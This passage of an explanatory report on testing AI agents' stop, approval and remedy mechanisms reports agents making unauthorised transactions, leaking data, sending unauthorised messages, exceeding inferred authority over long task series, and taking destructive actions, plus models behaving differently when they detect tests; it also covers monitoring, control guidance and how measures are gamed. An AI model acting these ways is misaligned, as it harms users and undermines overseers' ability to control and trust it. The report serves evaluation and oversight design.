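|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For Sol, a page of instructions prevented about four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions, so deployers who test the model without their own instructions may get a very different result. The instructions made much less difference to Astra. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks behind these rates, so readers can't apply the rule of three to the rates of zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has since covered newer models, and the older figures are now more useful as examples of test design.

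Some of OpenAI's tests of dots come closer to a stop drill. Partway through a task, OpenAI changed the agent's permissions or the task's scope, for example by withdrawing permission. The agent responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for explicit changes is still nearly 18%.

Another test gave the agent a series of tasks with different limits, and it often had to infer those limits from business records. The agent went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. A drill that lasts a few minutes may therefore miss faults that appear over a working day.

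OpenAI also tests its automated reviewer for both missed violations and wrongful refusals. It wrote 30 forbidden actions for each of six categories to see how many the reviewer caught, and replayed 5,000 ordinary requests from employees to see how often the reviewer refused them.

These tests are useful for checking whether an agent asks first and stays within its permissions, but they reveal little about what happens after a mistake. They don't measure how long a person takes to press a stop button or whether a complaint leads to a remedy, and the confirmation tests cover only the user's approval. The closest thing to a restoration score comes from the card for an earlier model, which, according to thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, suggests that recovery from unwanted deletions works about half the time. This result comes from a test environment, and Zhu and Cai note that developers often evaluate recovery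 only in settings they can reset.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In a simulation of its employees' coding work, OpenAI found signs of this in Astra's written reasoning in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% for the several models that had done the original work. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Anthropic reported in June that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

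### What NIST and the Singapore Consensus ask for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. One part, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3* reproduces, asks them to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and to include the results in their evaluations. It suggests measuring:

- how well error reporting works
- the types of appeal, how often people file them and what happens to them
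- how many people take part in giving feedback, and how many know that they can

The last item is unusually helpful, because a low appeal rate means little if nobody knows about the appeals desk. An airline could ask a random sample of passengers whose bookings its agent had changed whether they knew about the desk. But the guidance sets no target for any of these measures and doesn't mention how long a decision takes.

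The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives more guidance on stopping agents and undoing their actions. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities, took part. Its companion report on agents calls for people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls the agent can't tamper with. Deployers should decide in advance what will trigger an intervention. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs has to halt the agent and reverse its effects when necessary.

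The report also recommends relaxing approval requirements only as an agent demonstrates reliability, and a deployer can't do that responsibly without measuring reliability. Monitoring should run independently of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own reports. But the principle on interruptions sets no passing threshold, such as a maximum number of actions the agent may take after being told to stop. The report acknowledges that its principles don't rule out harm to people who had no part in an agent's operation.

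Together, the two documents support most of what the three drills measure. A deployer still has to choose the numbers, and a regulator who wants to compare airlines would have to require them all to use the same ones.

### How can people game the results?

Staff may learn to recognise test bookings, especially if the dummy passengers have obviously fake names. Outside testers with ordinary names and real tickets are harder to spot. The airline should tell its staff that drills happen but not when. It should not discipline individuals over the results, because that would give staff a reason to watch for tests instead of mistakes.

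Each measure can also be gamed. An agent that asks for confirmation before every step will get a perfect confirmation score while tiring its users, so testers should also count unnecessary questions. A target for fast decisions can lead reviewers to grant every appeal, which testers would detect when the unjustified appeals were granted. A company might also fix a fault after a failed drill, start a new series and publish only the clean results. Starting a new series is acceptable if the company also publishes the earlier failures and describes what it changed.

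Cost is a better reason for weak tests. Suppose a drill costs $40 in staff time and fees. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 300 drills without a failure, which cost $12,000. Repeating this for each combination of six action types and two groups of people takes 3,600 drills and costs $144,000.

The airline can run most of these tests in a copy of its booking system, where it can cancel the last seat on a plane without harming a real passenger. Some tests have to be live, because a copy won't show whether anyone answers the phone on a Sunday night. During live tests, the airline should keep a spare seat in case a planted cancellation leads to a real sale. Test appeals also take reviewers away from real appeals. At five minutes each, 120 test appeals use ten hours of staff time, so the airline should spread them over several weeks.

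### Average, weakest step or final outcome?

If a deployer averages its results into one figure, strong steps can hide a weak one. The Contestability Assessment Scale described earlier has the same fault. Suppose an agent wrongly cancels 100 bookings. Of the passengers, 95 receive notice, 86 reach a reviewer and 77 win, but only 15 get their seats back. The success rates of the four steps are 95%, 91%, 90% and 19%, which average 74%.

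The weakest step's 19% is a much more realistic estimate, but it is still slightly too high. Some passengers drop out at earlier steps, so 15% end up with a seat.

Scoring a system by its weakest safeguard is too harsh when one safeguard can make up for another. If staff block the resale of half of all wrongly cancelled seats and later find equally good seats for 80% of the other affected passengers, 90% of those affected still travel as planned, even though the weakest safeguard works only 50% of the time.

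Counting final outcomes handles both cases, so that is the best headline figure for each type of action and each group. Results for the separate steps are still worth publishing because they show what to repair. In the example with 100 cancelled bookings, notifying the five passengers who were missed would probably return one more seat at most. If holding seats for longer raised the last step's success rate from 19% to 80%, about 62 passengers would get their seats back instead of 15.
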